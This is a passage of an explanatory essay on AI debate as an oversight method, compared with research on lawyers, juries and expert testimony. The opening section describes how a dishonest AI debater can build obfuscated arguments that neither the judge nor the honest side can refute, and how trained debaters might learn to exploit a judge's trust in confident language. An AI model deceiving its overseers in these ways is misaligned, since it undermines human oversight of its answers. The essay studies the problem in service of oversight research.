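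Alice can split each assertion in the same way, using a new unknown each time. After 20 rounds she has 1,048,576 assertions. Exactly one is false, and all are equally likely to be the false one. Unlike in the ledger debate, Bob can only guess at each split, so he does no better than a judge who tosses a coin.

A judge would probably wonder what prime factors have to do with a bridge. Barnes and Christiano worried that debaters could do the same thing with steps that looked relevant. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they were studying, including one about a ball on a string and one about a circular train track.

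Bob can object that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say that about any long and correct argument. Either way, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater vouches for and the other says is flawed. Spot checks hardly help. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 20 steps at random will find the mistake 2% of the time.

Bob may have good reasons for his suspicion but be unable to pass them on. For example, a physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may feel that an approach only makes things messier. That feeling is evidence, but the physicist can't break it down into steps for a layperson to check, because it comes from experience. Barnes and Christiano think debate is better suited to knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning than to knowledge from finding patterns in data.

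Making the debaters equally competent would not solve this problem, because an equally competent expert can't find the flaw either. The problem also challenges the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, since Alice can build her argument with little computing power, while refuting it may take more than either debater has.

The PSPACE theorem avoided the difficulty by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters are limited, a judge can essentially trust only what the honest side could verify with its own resources. In complexity theory, this means debate can settle only questions in the class MA, rather than all of PSPACE. The answers to MA questions have proofs short enough to write out in full and check quickly, using some random choices.

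Their evidence came from human debaters, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Still, the problem was serious enough that researchers later designed a protocol, prover-estimator debate, to deal with it.

### Where the two views part

AI debate can tolerate somewhat unequal debaters if a large difference in skill changes only a few verdicts, but even a slight advantage for the dishonest side is dangerous if a small difference changes many. To measure how much skill affects verdicts, researchers need similar cases argued by different lawyers, as in Philadelphia, where murder defendants got either a public defender or appointed counsel more or less by chance.

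The two views also disagree about whether a weak judge can use a good rebuttal. Supporters of debate think of rebuttals like Bob's, which end with a payment that anyone can look up. Sceptics think of a physicist's objection that only another physicist can understand. If the supporters are right, the same judge should become more accurate as both debaters improve, whereas if the sceptics are right, accuracy will level off or fall.

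Training could make debate more or less reliable. A debater that learns that the judge trusts confident language will use more of it. Supporters of debate expect the opponent to learn to expose this tactic, since that also wins debates. But the opponent might find it easier to copy the tactic, and then both debaters would get better at exploiting the judge without becoming more honest.

Finally, they disagree about whether rules can close either gap. Rules can change who wins. *Standards of Proof and Civil Litigation* (Guerra, Luppi and Parisi, 2019) models lawsuits in which both sides know the truth and the court doesn't, as in AI debate. In one example, a plaintiff with a very strong case wins only 25% of the time when the court requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. By the same formula, that plaintiff would almost certainly win if the court asked only which side was more likely to be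 right.

A standard of proof favours one role in a lawsuit, regardless of who is telling the truth. The designer of an AI debate doesn't know which side is honest, so a useful rule has to help whichever side is honest.

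## How much the lawyer changes the outcome of a criminal case

From April 1993, a clerk in Philadelphia assigned lawyers by rotation to murder defendants who could not afford one. Every fifth defendant got a public defender, and the rest got private lawyers appointed by the court. Both groups faced the same prosecutors and trial judges, but the defendants with public defenders were much less likely to receive a life sentence. Researchers have found smaller differences in other courts, and several of their results suggest that a lawyer's pay and preparation matter at least as much as talent.

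### Why conviction rates mislead

Suppose every lawyer in a city is equally good, and the prosecution wins 80% of the cases in which it has strong evidence and 30% of the others. Suppose also that it has strong evidence against 30% of defendants who hire their own lawyer and 70% of those who use a public defender. Privately hired lawyers would then lose 45% of their cases and public defenders 65%, a 20-point gap entirely due to the strength of the evidence against their clients.

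Private lawyers and public defenders end up with different clients for several reasons. A busy private lawyer can turn down a hopeless case, while a public defender usually can't. People with steady jobs can pay a fee, and they also tend to have shorter criminal records. Hoffman and colleagues studied felony cases filed in Denver in 2002 and found that retained counsel got better results than public defenders. They suggested that some defendants who can only just afford a lawyer may borrow the money if they think they can win and otherwise use a public defender.

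Researchers can adjust for anything the court records, such as the charge and the defendant's earlier arrests, but usually not for how convincing the eyewitness is. Unrecorded differences like this can greatly change the estimated effect of a lawyer. When Anderson and Heaton adjusted for recorded differences in the Philadelphia data in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (2012), public defenders seemed to have no effect on murder convictions and to lower the chance of a life sentence by only 5 percentage points. When they used the rotation instead, they estimated that public defenders lowered the chance of a murder conviction by 11 points and of a life sentence by 16.

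Rotation helps because the lawyer assigned doesn't depend on the client or the case. With enough cases, each type of lawyer gets about the same share of shaky eyewitnesses, good alibis and confessions, and their cases are also similar in ways that nobody recorded.

### Every fifth murder defendant

Anderson and Heaton analysed the cases of 3,157 defendants charged with murder between 1994 and 2005. The clerk assigned 2,677 of them to appointed counsel and 480 to the Defender Association of Philadelphia, the nonprofit that serves as the city's public defender. The association received 15% of the defendants instead of 20%, partly because the clerk skipped its turn when it already represented someone else in the same case.

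The two groups were similar in age, race, neighbourhood and criminal record, but not identical. For example, 44% of the public defender's group had faced an earlier theft charge, compared with 38.5% of the other group. The differences across 29 characteristics were no larger than chance could easily produce.

Many defendants then changed lawyers. Only 59.2% of those assigned to the public defender still had one at their formal arraignment, the hearing at which Anderson and Heaton recorded who represented them. Some had hired a private lawyer, and others had to switch because of a conflict of interest, such as when the association had once represented a witness. The association took cases from the other group to replace the ones it lost, so 15.5% of the defendants first assigned to appointed counsel ended up with a public defender.

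Comparing defendants by the lawyer they ended up with would bring back the sorting that the rotation had removed. Anderson and Heaton therefore used the original assignment as an "instrument", something that affects which lawyer a defendant gets but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome.

The calculation is simplest for life sentences. Of the defendants assigned to appointed counsel, 26.2% received one, compared with 19.5% of those assigned to the public defender. That is a difference of 6.7 points. But the assignment changed the type of lawyer for only about 44 defendants in every 100 (59.2 minus 15.5). If it affected sentences only through the lawyer, those 44 must account for the whole difference:

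effect of having a public defender = 6.7 ÷ 0.437 = 15.3 percentage points

This is an estimate for defendants whose lawyer depended on their place in the log book. It does not cover people who would have hired a private lawyer whatever the clerk wrote. Anderson and Heaton's preferred estimates also adjust for the defendant's record, the charges and other details:

| Outcome | Average for defendants assigned to appointed counsel | Estimated effect of a public defender | Significant after correction for multiple comparisons? |
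|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | −3.7 points | No |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | −11.0 points | No |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | −16.1 points | Yes |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | −2.6 years | Yes |

In relative terms, public defenders reduced murder convictions by 19%, life sentences by 62% and expected time in prison by 24%. Most of the sentences were still running, so Anderson and Heaton estimated the time in prison from national records of how long prisoners of the same age with similar sentences had served.

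The evidence for an effect on murder convictions is much weaker than the evidence for an effect on life sentences. Without the adjustments, the estimated effect is 5 points, and the true effect could easily be zero. With them, the estimate is 11 points, and chance alone would produce a difference that large just under 5% of the time, which is the usual threshold for significance. Anderson and Heaton tested nine outcomes, which made it more likely that at least one would pass by luck, and the murder-conviction result was no longer significant after they applied a standard correction for this. Dividing by 0.437 also more than doubles any accidental difference between the groups, which may be why the adjustments changed this estimate so much.

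The public defenders' clients were 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty than appointed counsel's clients, 28% of whom did so. About the same proportion of each group were convicted of something, so the public defenders did not get their results mainly by winning acquittals. Anderson and Heaton suggest that public defenders may have persuaded more clients to admit to a lesser charge, which spared them a murder conviction and a life sentence. Appointed counsel's clients more often went to trial, giving up the benefit of a deal without gaining much chance of acquittal.

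Public defenders may have been better at trials too. In 89 cases with two defendants, one represented by a public defender and the other by appointed counsel, 25 of the public defenders' clients were acquitted on every charge, compared with 16 of the appointed counsel's clients. The difference could reflect skill at trial, skill at choosing which cases to take to trial, or both.

Nobody knows how many of these defendants had committed murder, so a lower conviction rate is not necessarily a more accurate one. But the rotation gave both types of lawyer roughly the same mix of guilty and innocent clients. If the 11-point estimate is right, the error rates for the two groups must therefore add up to at least 11%, whatever the true share of guilty defendants. Suppose, for example, that half of each group was guilty of murder. Of appointed counsel's clients, 56.5% were convicted of murder, so at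 least 6.5% of their outcomes were wrong. Of public defenders' clients, 45.5% were convicted of murder, so at least 4.5% of their outcomes were wrong.

The Elo scale gives another way to express the size of the effect. With appointed counsel, a defendant's odds of avoiding a murder conviction were 43.5 to 56.5, or 0.77 to 1. If a public defender lowered the conviction rate from 56.5% to 45.5%, the odds became 1.20 to 1, which is 1.56 times as high:

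400 × log₁₀(1.56) ≈ 77 points

This is only an illustration. The figures include guilty pleas, so many of these "wins" and "losses" were agreements between the two sides, not jury trials. The true figure could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 160 points. It also depends on what counts as winning. If winning means avoiding a life sentence, the same calculation makes a public defender worth about 200 points.

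### Why the public defenders did better

Anderson and Heaton interviewed three judges, four current or recent public defenders and 13 lawyers who had taken appointments. Most of the explanations they heard were about preparation. Anderson had worked for the Defender Association from 1996 to 2004, in a unit that handled death-penalty appeals, which is a reason for some caution about the interviews, though it doesn't affect the clerk's log book.

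Appointed lawyers in Philadelphia had little financial reason to prepare. They received a flat fee for preparation, $1,333 if the case ended before trial and $2,000 if it went to trial. Each full day in court paid another $400, so five days of trial paid as much as all the work beforehand. Lawyers in federal death-penalty trials spent an average of 1,889 hours on each case. Anderson and Heaton calculated that two appointed lawyers who worked that much would have earned just over $2 an hour.

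The fees also discouraged appointed lawyers from taking the time to persuade a client to accept a deal. A young defendant facing decades in prison may need many meetings before trusting a lawyer who recommends pleading guilty. Salaried public defenders could hold those meetings. One appointed lawyer told the researchers that time with the client was "highly overrated," and generally took clients at their word if they said they wanted a trial.

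Public defenders had more help as well. Two of them worked on every murder case from the start, with investigators and with specialists who looked into the client's background for reasons to reduce the sentence. Their office could pay for expert witnesses from its own budget, but appointed counsel had to ask a judge for the money, and judges sometimes refused.

Those judges also chose the appointed lawyers. A lawyer who filed many motions and asked for several experts used the court's time and money, and might worry that the judge would not appoint them again. At least one appointed lawyer denied that this affected anyone's work, but public defenders did not have to think about it.

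Finally, most appointed counsel worked alone. One of them said that defence lawyers easily come to believe a theory of the case is stronger than it is. A colleague might point out the weakness before the jury notices it. Others said they weren't isolated, because they discussed cases with lawyers they knew at the courthouse.

Some interviewees thought the appointed lawyers were at least as skilled in the courtroom. If so, a gap in preparation may have outweighed any advantage in talent. But the two types of lawyer differed in pay, staffing, independence and working habits, so the rotation can't show which difference mattered most.

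Many public defender offices pass a client from one lawyer to another as the case moves from the first hearing to trial. The American Bar Association strongly prefers that one lawyer handle the whole case. In *Assembly-Line Public Defense*, Abrams and Goonetilleke (2025) isolated the effect of this continuity by studying the Defender Association of Philadelphia, which partly switched to one lawyer per case. They found no evidence that the change helped defendants. Having a single familiar lawyer may therefore matter less than many lawyers assume.

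### San Francisco and the federal courts

Philadelphia paid appointed counsel unusually little, so the gap there may be larger than in most places. San Francisco is a useful comparison because, under the State Bar of California's guidelines, appointed counsel should earn about as much as comparable public defenders.

In *Make or Buy?*, Shem-Tov studied San Francisco cases with several defendants. The public defender's office avoids representing more than one defendant in a case, because one may want to blame another, so the rest get appointed counsel. Shem-Tov could therefore compare 7,164 defendants with others arrested over the same incident, who usually faced the same trial judge and much of the same evidence.

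Public defenders reduced the chance of conviction by 3.9 percentage points, or 6.4%. They reduced the chance of a prison sentence by 1.8 points, a 22% reduction because only about 8% of defendants went to prison. Prison terms were also about 10% shorter. Public defenders had no clear effect on sentences to local jails, which hold people for shorter periods.

Philadelphia assigned lawyers at random, but here a public defender chose which defendant to represent. The lawyer had about an hour before the first hearing to read the police reports and talk to the defendants. The head of the office said its policy was to take the person in the most trouble, while the local bar association suspected it of taking the easiest case. Shem-Tov found no sign of either in the defendants' charges, criminal records, ages or races, although the lawyer could have noticed something that the data don't include.

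Comparing codefendants can also mislead, because one defendant's lawyer can affect the other's case. If a public defender gets illegally obtained evidence thrown out, both defendants benefit and the comparison will understate the lawyer's value. If the public defender's client gets a good deal by testifying against the other defendant, the comparison will overstate that value.

Iyengar compared public defenders with appointed counsel in federal courts that assigned cases to them at random. Expected sentences were 16% shorter for public defenders' clients. The reduction in Philadelphia was 31% by a similar measure, and Anderson and Heaton note that Iyengar's estimate is precise enough to rule out a federal effect that large. They suggest that lawyers may matter more in murder cases or that Philadelphia's fees may have made its appointed counsel worse. Federal courts pay appointed counsel by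 the hour, so those lawyers are paid for extra preparation.

### Defendants who hire their own lawyer

Defendants hire retained counsel themselves instead of being assigned them by rotation, so it is much harder to compare these lawyers with the ones defendants get for free. Cohen compared public defenders, appointed counsel and retained counsel using felony cases from the 75 largest American counties in 2004 and 2006. Defendants with appointed counsel had worse outcomes than those with either of the other two types of lawyer. That fits the results from Philadelphia and San Francisco, but statistical adjustments to court records can't show what would have happened if the same defendants had had different lawyers.

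*Indigent Injustice* (Duhart Clarke, Zottola and colleagues, 2024) combined 41 American studies covering more than 2.4 million cases. Compared with defendants who had retained counsel, those with either kind of free lawyer had odds of conviction 1.34 times as high and odds of incarceration 2.22 times as high. For instance, if 60% of defendants with retained counsel were convicted, the conviction rate for those with free lawyers would be about 67%.

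They also compared the two kinds of free lawyer. The odds of conviction for public defenders' clients were 0.63 times those for appointed counsel's clients. Public defenders' clients were more likely to plead guilty, as in Philadelphia, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they went to prison or jail.

The studies behind these averages found very different results. Nearly all the variation between the conviction studies reflected real differences rather than chance, so their average may not describe any particular court. There were also signs that some smaller studies had gone unpublished or had left out the figures needed to include them in the averages.

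Duhart Clarke and colleagues compared the clients of retained counsel and of public defenders with the clients of appointed counsel, and found that retained counsel's clients did better on more outcomes than public defenders' clients did. They concluded that bias against poor defendants was a more likely explanation than bad lawyers. The evidence does not establish this, because combining 41 studies can't remove differences between clients that the original studies didn't measure. Public defenders and appointed counsel may also have less time for each case than retained counsel.

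*Is Your Lawyer a Lemon?* (Agan, Freedman and Owens, 2017) tests whether the same lawyer gets better results when the client is paying. It uses data from Bexar County, Texas, which includes San Antonio. The county relied almost entirely on appointed counsel for people who couldn't pay, and two-thirds of the lawyers in the data also represented paying clients in the same year.

They analysed 64,209 felony charges filed between 2005 and 2013. Appointed counsel's clients were 18.3 points more likely to end up with a conviction than retained counsel's. Agan and colleagues divided this gap into three parts:

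| Source of the gap in convictions | Share of the gap | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between cases, including the charge, the defendant's record and the trial judge | 44% | 8 |
| Differences between lawyers | 10% | 2 |
| Unexplained, even for the same lawyer in the same year | 46% | 8 |

Differences between lawyers accounted for so little of the gap in outcomes that their share could be zero. Bexar County's appointed counsel therefore do not seem to have lost more often mainly because they were worse lawyers, and many of them did better when their clients paid them.

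The unexplained part could reflect a better match between lawyer and client, since paying clients can choose someone they trust. Agan and colleagues looked at the lawyers' race, gender, experience and distance from the client's home. Defendants who happened to get the kind of lawyer that similar people chose for themselves did little better than other defendants.

Effort is a more likely explanation. The same lawyers finished their appointed cases 13% sooner. In a 2010 survey, lawyers in the county said they typically spent fewer hours, filed fewer motions and attended fewer hearings for appointed clients. A local firm charged between $1,000 and $4,000 to defend someone with no record against a minor marijuana charge. An appointed lawyer could receive $500 if the client pleaded guilty, which would pay for two and a half hours at the typical local rate of $200 an hour.

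Paying clients may also differ in ways that the records miss, such as having better evidence or being more willing to help with their own defence. Agan and colleagues checked for this in several ways and concluded that unrecorded differences between cases probably played only a small part. But this evidence is less secure than evidence from a rotation, because no one decided at random who would pay.

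The lawyers themselves mattered more at sentencing. Among convicted defendants, those with appointed counsel were 7.5 percentage points more likely to go to prison or jail, and differences between lawyers accounted for 41% of that gap. A lawyer's ability may therefore affect the sentence more than the verdict, at least in this county.

### Ability, pay and who takes the cases

Two groups of lawyers can get different results because some lawyers are better, because their pay gives them more reason to work, or because good lawyers avoid badly paid cases. The best evidence on ability comes from comparing lawyers who work under the same arrangements.

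*Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System* (Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh, 2026) studied 180 appointed lawyers in Travis County, Texas. The lawyers received minor criminal cases from a rotating list, so the researchers could estimate how much each lawyer changed the chance of a dismissal. That chance was 6 percentage points higher with a lawyer at the 90th percentile than with one at the 10th, a relative increase of 11%.

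Better lawyers made more difference for Black defendants than for White ones. An improvement of one standard deviation in lawyer quality raised the dismissal rate by about 4 percentage points for Black defendants and 2 for White defendants. This gap came mainly from cases where the law was less clear. Mikdash and colleagues estimate that if half of the appointed lawyers had been as good as the top 10%, the racial gap in jail sentences would have shrunk by 11%.

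These lawyers would be hard to pick out in advance, because the better ones tended to have less experience and were less likely to have attended a leading law school. Abrams and Yoon studied randomly assigned lawyers within the public defender's office in Clark County, Nevada, and found that experience did help. Each extra year was associated with a 1.7% shorter sentence, or about four days off the average of seven months. In San Francisco, however, public defenders did better than appointed counsel, although the typical client's lawyer had 6 years of experience in the first group and 22 in the second.

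In 2017, six North Carolina counties began paying appointed counsel a flat fee per case instead of an hourly rate. This came close to isolating the effect of pay, which would require changing how lawyers are paid without changing the lawyers or their cases. The state based the fees on the hours that lawyers had usually worked, so their expected income stayed about the same, but they no longer earned anything for an extra hour on a case.

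*Flat Fee Compensation, Lawyer Incentives, and Case Outcomes in Indigent Criminal Defense* (Lee, 2021) compared these counties with others that kept the hourly rate. Defendants in the six counties became 4.7 percentage points (11%) more likely to be convicted, mostly because more of them pleaded guilty, and 4.6 points (37%) more likely to go to prison or jail. Lawyers reported 11% fewer hours per case and finished cases 25% sooner. They were 36% more likely to finish a case on the day they first met the client.

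There was no sign of a large change in which lawyers took the work, so reduced effort is the most plausible explanation. But Lee also discusses an earlier study by Schwall of a switch to flat-fee contracts across South Carolina. Lawyers there reported 48% fewer hours, yet Schwall found no effect on defendants' outcomes. The studies may disagree partly because lawyers who no longer bill by the hour have less reason to record every hour, so actual hours may have fallen by less than reported hours.

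Lawyers seem to respond to whatever their fees reward, and flat fees do not always encourage guilty pleas. Philadelphia paid its appointed counsel extra for days in court, and they took more cases to trial than the public defenders did. Until July 2009, Bexar County paid a flat fee for a guilty plea but required lawyers to bill by the hour for a dismissal, and a judge could cut the bill. After the county extended the flat fee to dismissals, defendants' outcomes improved slightly, though Agan and colleagues regard this as only suggestive.

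The number of guilty pleas is a poor measure of a lawyer's work, because a plea can result from months of bargaining or from a lawyer wanting to finish the case quickly. More pleas were associated with shorter sentences in Philadelphia but with more incarceration in North Carolina.

Pay can also affect who takes the job. Roach found that the quality of lawyers accepting appointments fell as good lawyers' other opportunities improved. In San Francisco, public defenders had generally attended more selective law schools than appointed counsel, even though the pay was comparable. Shem-Tov found that the lawyers' backgrounds explained almost all of the difference in convictions but almost none of the difference in the length of prison terms. These estimates were too imprecise to settle how much of the public defenders' advantage came from the lawyers and how much from their office.

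Converting the main results to Elo points makes it easier to compare them. As with the figure for Philadelphia, these are rough illustrations, and the starting percentages are approximate for every place except Philadelphia:

| Comparison | Change in outcome | Advantage in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia: public defender instead of appointed counsel | Murder convictions fall from 56.5% to 45.5% | 77 |
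| Bexar County: same lawyer, paying client instead of appointed client | Convictions fall from 45% to 37% | 60 |
| Travis County: 90th-percentile lawyer instead of 10th | Dismissals rise from 50% to 56% | 42 |
| North Carolina: hourly pay instead of flat fees | Convictions fall from 47% to 43% | 33 |
| San Francisco: public defender instead of appointed counsel | Convictions fall from 63% to 59% | 28 |

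How a lawyer is paid appears to affect the outcome about as much as whether an appointed lawyer is very good or poor. All of these advantages are far smaller than the 290-point advantage from arguing for the truth in Michael and colleagues' debates between people, but the contests are so different that the comparison means little by itself. Many of the criminal cases never reached a jury, and the figures combine everything a defence lawyer does, from finding a witness to bargaining with the prosecutor, so we can't tell from them how much of the advantage comes from persuading people in a courtroom.

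## How juries and judges cope with unequal lawyers and expert disputes

Jurors know that a lawyer's job is to persuade them, so they may discount a polished performance and make allowances for a clumsy one. Anderson and Heaton quote a federal trial judge as saying that jurors "get it right if the judge presides fairly and judiciously." If so, a lawyer's skill helps in finding evidence and bargaining with the other side, but performing well at trial adds little. Disputes between experts are harder for jurors, who may not understand what the two sides are arguing about.

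### Whether jurors see through a better lawyer

Shinall (2010), in *Slipping Away from Justice*, analysed 320 felony jury trials from 2000 and 2001 in the Bronx, Los Angeles, Washington, DC, and Maricopa County, Arizona. Juries convicted in 48% of them, acquitted in 39% and failed to agree in 13%. The trial judge, the lawyers and the jurors rated the lawyers' skill on a scale from 1 to 7. Shinall estimated how the chance of conviction varied with these ratings, after adjusting for the type of crime, the race and sex of the defendant and victim, and the number of witnesses, experts and exhibits on each side.

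This table gives the change in the chance of conviction, in percentage points, associated with a rating one point higher:

| Who rated the lawyers | Prosecutor rated one point higher | Defence lawyer rated one point higher |
|---|---|---|
| Trial judge | +0.8 | −1.7 |
| Opposing lawyer | +5.3 | −0.5 |
| Jurors | +30.4 | −4.2 |

Only the 30.4-point figure is statistically significant. A one-point difference in the jurors' average rating of the prosecutor is large, because that average varied little between trials. A more typical difference of 0.7 points corresponds to about 21 percentage points, which is still a lot.

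Shinall concluded that the prosecutor's skill affects the verdict but the defence lawyer's does not. A plausible reason is that the prosecution has to prove every part of its case beyond a reasonable doubt, while the defence doesn't have to prove anything, so a prosecutor's mistakes do more damage.

However, the timing of the ratings casts doubt on this conclusion. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005), which uses data from the same project, explains that trial judges and lawyers rated skill before the verdict, but jurors received their questionnaires afterwards. A juror who has just voted to convict may well decide that the prosecutor did a good job. The ratings made before the verdict had no clear connection with it.

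Jurors may also give a prosecutor credit for having a strong case. Shinall adjusts for the number of witnesses and exhibits but can't measure how convincing they were. In the same analysis, each additional defence expert was associated with a 34-point higher chance of conviction. Defence experts probably don't cause convictions on that scale, and Shinall suggests that defendants may need more experts when the evidence against them is strong. If the adjustments missed that difference in evidence, they may also have missed differences in the strength of the prosecutors' cases.

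The data leave open whether the defence lawyer's skill matters. A one-point increase in jurors' rating of the defence lawyer could plausibly lower the chance of conviction by as much as 14 percentage points or raise it by as much as 6. Courts had appointed the defence lawyers in about four-fifths of the trials, and Shinall acknowledges that the sample may not include any exceptionally skilled ones.

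The trial judges and jurors disagreed about which side had the better lawyers. On average, trial judges rated the defence slightly higher, at 5.1 against 4.9, while jurors rated the prosecution higher, at 4.8 against 4.4. The defence lawyers had practised for 14 years on average and the prosecutors for 9, so jurors weren't simply rating experience.

The psychologists Daniel Linz, Steven Penrod and Elaine McDonald had the same difficulty finding an effect in an earlier study, which Shinall describes. They sent students to watch 50 trials and asked the students, the jurors and the lawyers to rate each lawyer's performance. None of the ratings had a statistically significant effect on the outcome, though 50 trials may have been too few to detect one. Prosecutors' ratings of themselves closely matched the jurors' ratings, but defence lawyers greatly overrated their own courtroom skills.

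A lawyer's skill may matter more before the trial. Shinall's data include only cases that reached a jury, so they can't show who got a good plea bargain. In Travis County, Texas, Mikdash and colleagues found signs that better lawyers got their results through work such as negotiating with prosecutors. That kind of skill would affect case outcomes without any juror having to judge the lawyer's arguments.

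### When the trial judge and the jury disagree

Trial judges have watched hundreds of lawyers, so they should be harder to impress than jurors. If better lawyers often mislead juries, trial judges should often disagree with the verdicts and be able to say why.

For *The American Jury* (1966), the first large study of how juries decide, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 trial judges about 3,576 criminal trials from the 1950s. For each trial, the judge reported the jury's verdict and the verdict the judge would have reached alone. If each hung jury counts as half a conviction and half an acquittal, judge and jury agreed in 78% of trials. In 19%, the jury acquitted someone the judge would have convicted, and in 3% the reverse happened.

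The judges also explained why they thought the jury had decided differently. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) reports how much weight Kalven and Zeisel gave each reason. Different views of the evidence accounted for 54% of the disagreements, and the jury's feelings about the defendant or the law for 40%. The remaining 6% covered unequal lawyers and facts that only the judge knew. Disagreements, including those about which charge the defendant was guilty of, arose in 30% of trials, so by this measure unequal lawyers changed the jury's verdict in fewer than 2 trials in 100.

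This is probably an underestimate, because the method detects an unequal contest only when it sways the jury but not the trial judge. If a lawyer persuades both, the judge and jury agree. They also agree when a lawyer fails to find evidence, such as the shop's receipt in the robbery example, because neither of them sees it. Kalven and Zeisel also had to rely on the judges' accounts of what had influenced the jurors, because nobody asked the jurors.

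Eisenberg and colleagues repeated the comparison using 318 trials from the four places that Shinall studied. Trial judges and juries agreed 75% of the time, which is not significantly different from the earlier 78%. Agreement ranged from 64% in Washington to 89% in Maricopa County. The questionnaires asked about the lawyers' skill, but Eisenberg and colleagues did not test whether unequal skill explained the disagreements.

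The researchers' main explanation for why judges and juries disagree is that juries need stronger evidence to convict. When trial judges rated the evidence for conviction at 4 on a scale of 1 to 7, they would have convicted about 65% of the time, while juries convicted about half the time. Judge and jury disagreed in 30% of the trials where the judge considered the evidence middling, compared with 14% of those where the judge considered it strong. If a lawyer's performance can change a verdict, it is most likely to do so when the evidence is middling.

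When judge and jury disagree, one of them is wrong, so the rate of disagreement sets a minimum for their error rates, as the difference in conviction rates did in Philadelphia. If they disagree in 25% of trials and make mistakes equally often, each is wrong in at least one trial in eight. The true rate could be much higher, because they can also agree on the wrong verdict.

Farrell and Givelber used the same data to ask whether juries depart from the evidence because of their values. They found that evidence and other considerations affected both trial judges and juries, so we can't assume that the judge is the one who gets it right.

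None of these studies establishes who was actually guilty. Talia Harmon and William Lofquist came closer in 2005 by comparing two groups of people sentenced to death: those whom courts later exonerated, and those whom states executed despite reason to believe they were innocent. If everyone in both groups was innocent, differences in guilt can't explain why only some survived. Anderson and Heaton cite this work as evidence that the lawyer's skill affected the outcome of capital cases.

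The comparison is valuable because it holds the truth constant while the lawyers vary, but it has two limits. Deciding which executed people were innocent takes judgement, since courts rarely reopen a case after an execution. The comparison also includes only people who had already been wrongly convicted, so it is better evidence of whether a good lawyer can correct a mistake than of whether jurors see through a bad argument.

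### Whether anyone in court can spot bad science

Most criminal trials are not very technical. In the data Eisenberg and colleagues used, trial judges considered the evidence highly complex in only 13 of 289 trials. They agreed with the jury in 7 of those 13 (54%), compared with 76% of the simplest trials and 81% of those in between. Thirteen trials are far too few to show whether juries do worse when the evidence is hard to follow, so experiments are a better source.

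Many of these experiments respond to *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a Supreme Court case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. The Court made federal trial judges responsible for keeping unreliable science out of trials, and it expected cross-examination and opposing evidence to expose any that got through. AI debate relies on much the same assumption.

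The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera has tested this assumption for three decades and reviews the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. In a typical experiment, participants read about or watch a fictional trial in which an expert relies on a scientific study. Some participants get a sound version of the study, and others get a deliberately flawed one. Unlike researchers who study real trials, the experimenters know whether the science is sound. Participants who can judge the evidence should trust the sound version more than the flawed one.

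In one experiment, trial judges were about as willing to let jurors hear flawed versions of a psychologist's study as a sound version. The study tested whether sexually suggestive material changes how men treat women at work. One flawed version had no control group of men who had not seen the material. Another had a confound, some other difference between the groups that could explain the result. In a third, the experimenters' expectations could have influenced what they observed.

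Lawyers who received the same materials did no better. Of the lawyers, 95% said they would ask the trial judge to exclude the testimony, and the study's quality made no difference to their answer. In their planned cross-examinations, they attacked the design of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones. When lawyers object to sound and flawed studies alike, their objections do not help the jury tell good evidence from bad.

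Jurors can sometimes spot a flaw without help. In *I Spy with My Little Eye*, McAuliff and Duckworth (2010) found that mock jurors rated a study without a control group lower than a sound one, but did not notice a confound or experimenter bias. In other experiments that Kovera reviews, jurors did not notice a missing control group either. McAuliff and Duckworth also found that mock jurors were more inclined to think the defendant guilty if the study without a control group had been published. Publication seems to have reassured them despite the flaw.

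### An opposing expert can make jurors doubt everyone

An opposing expert can lower jurors' trust in bad science without making them any better at recognising it. Suppose jurors who hear only one expert accept the expert's conclusion 70% of the time, whether the study is sound or flawed. If an opposing expert teaches them to tell the difference, they might still accept the sound study 70% of the time but accept the flawed one only 30% of the time. If the opposing expert only makes them more suspicious of both studies, they might accept each 50% of the time. Average acceptance is 50% in both cases, but the jurors are better at telling sound science from flawed science only in the first.

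Levett and Kovera tested this in 2008 by having participants read a trial transcript in which the defence called an expert. They varied the quality of that expert's research. They also varied the prosecution's response, which was either no opposing expert, an ordinary opposing expert, or one who specifically discussed the first expert's methods.

The jurors became suspicious of both experts. They convicted more often when the prosecution called an expert, regardless of whether the defence expert's research was sound or the prosecution's expert discussed the methods. An honest expert therefore lost support just because another expert disagreed. This kind of doubt harms the side that relies on expert evidence even when its science is good, and the other side can benefit without a valid objection.

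Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, found the same pattern in three further studies, including a sexual harassment trial and a murder trial. Levett also tried several ways to make opposing experts more useful, but the results were inconclusive. According to Kovera's review, jurors doubted both experts because they took the disagreement as a sign that other scientists did not generally accept the research.

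In Jones and Kovera (2015), jurors did become better at distinguishing reliable from unreliable evidence when the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to explain each flaw in the study and how it undermined the conclusion. This is one experiment, but it suggests that jurors can use a technical objection if someone breaks it into steps they can follow, as supporters of AI debate would expect.

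Another experiment gives only limited support for opposing experts. In a mock sexual assault trial with 155 participants, a prosecution expert made invalid claims about hair found at the scene. More participants voted not guilty when a defence expert explained the limits of those claims. But every participant heard invalid claims, so the experiment can't show whether the defence expert would have undermined valid claims just as much.

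### Cross-examination works for some flaws

Cross-examination might work better than a second expert, since it makes the first expert answer for flaws in their evidence. Austin and Kovera (2015) found that questions from a scientifically informed lawyer helped jurors recognise the problem with a study that had no control group. In other experiments in Kovera's review, similar questioning did not help when a study failed to measure what it was supposed to, or when a psychological test was unreliable.

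The difference may be how much background knowledge each objection requires. If a lawyer asks how men who had not seen the suggestive material behaved, and the expert admits that nobody checked, most jurors can see why that matters. Jurors need more background to judge the objection that a test is unreliable, meaning that it gives different scores when the same person retakes it or another examiner marks it. A lawyer can get the expert to state the test's reliability score, but jurors still have to know what score is good enough. The first exchange is like looking up one payment in the ledger, while the second is closer to the physicist's objection that only another physicist can assess.

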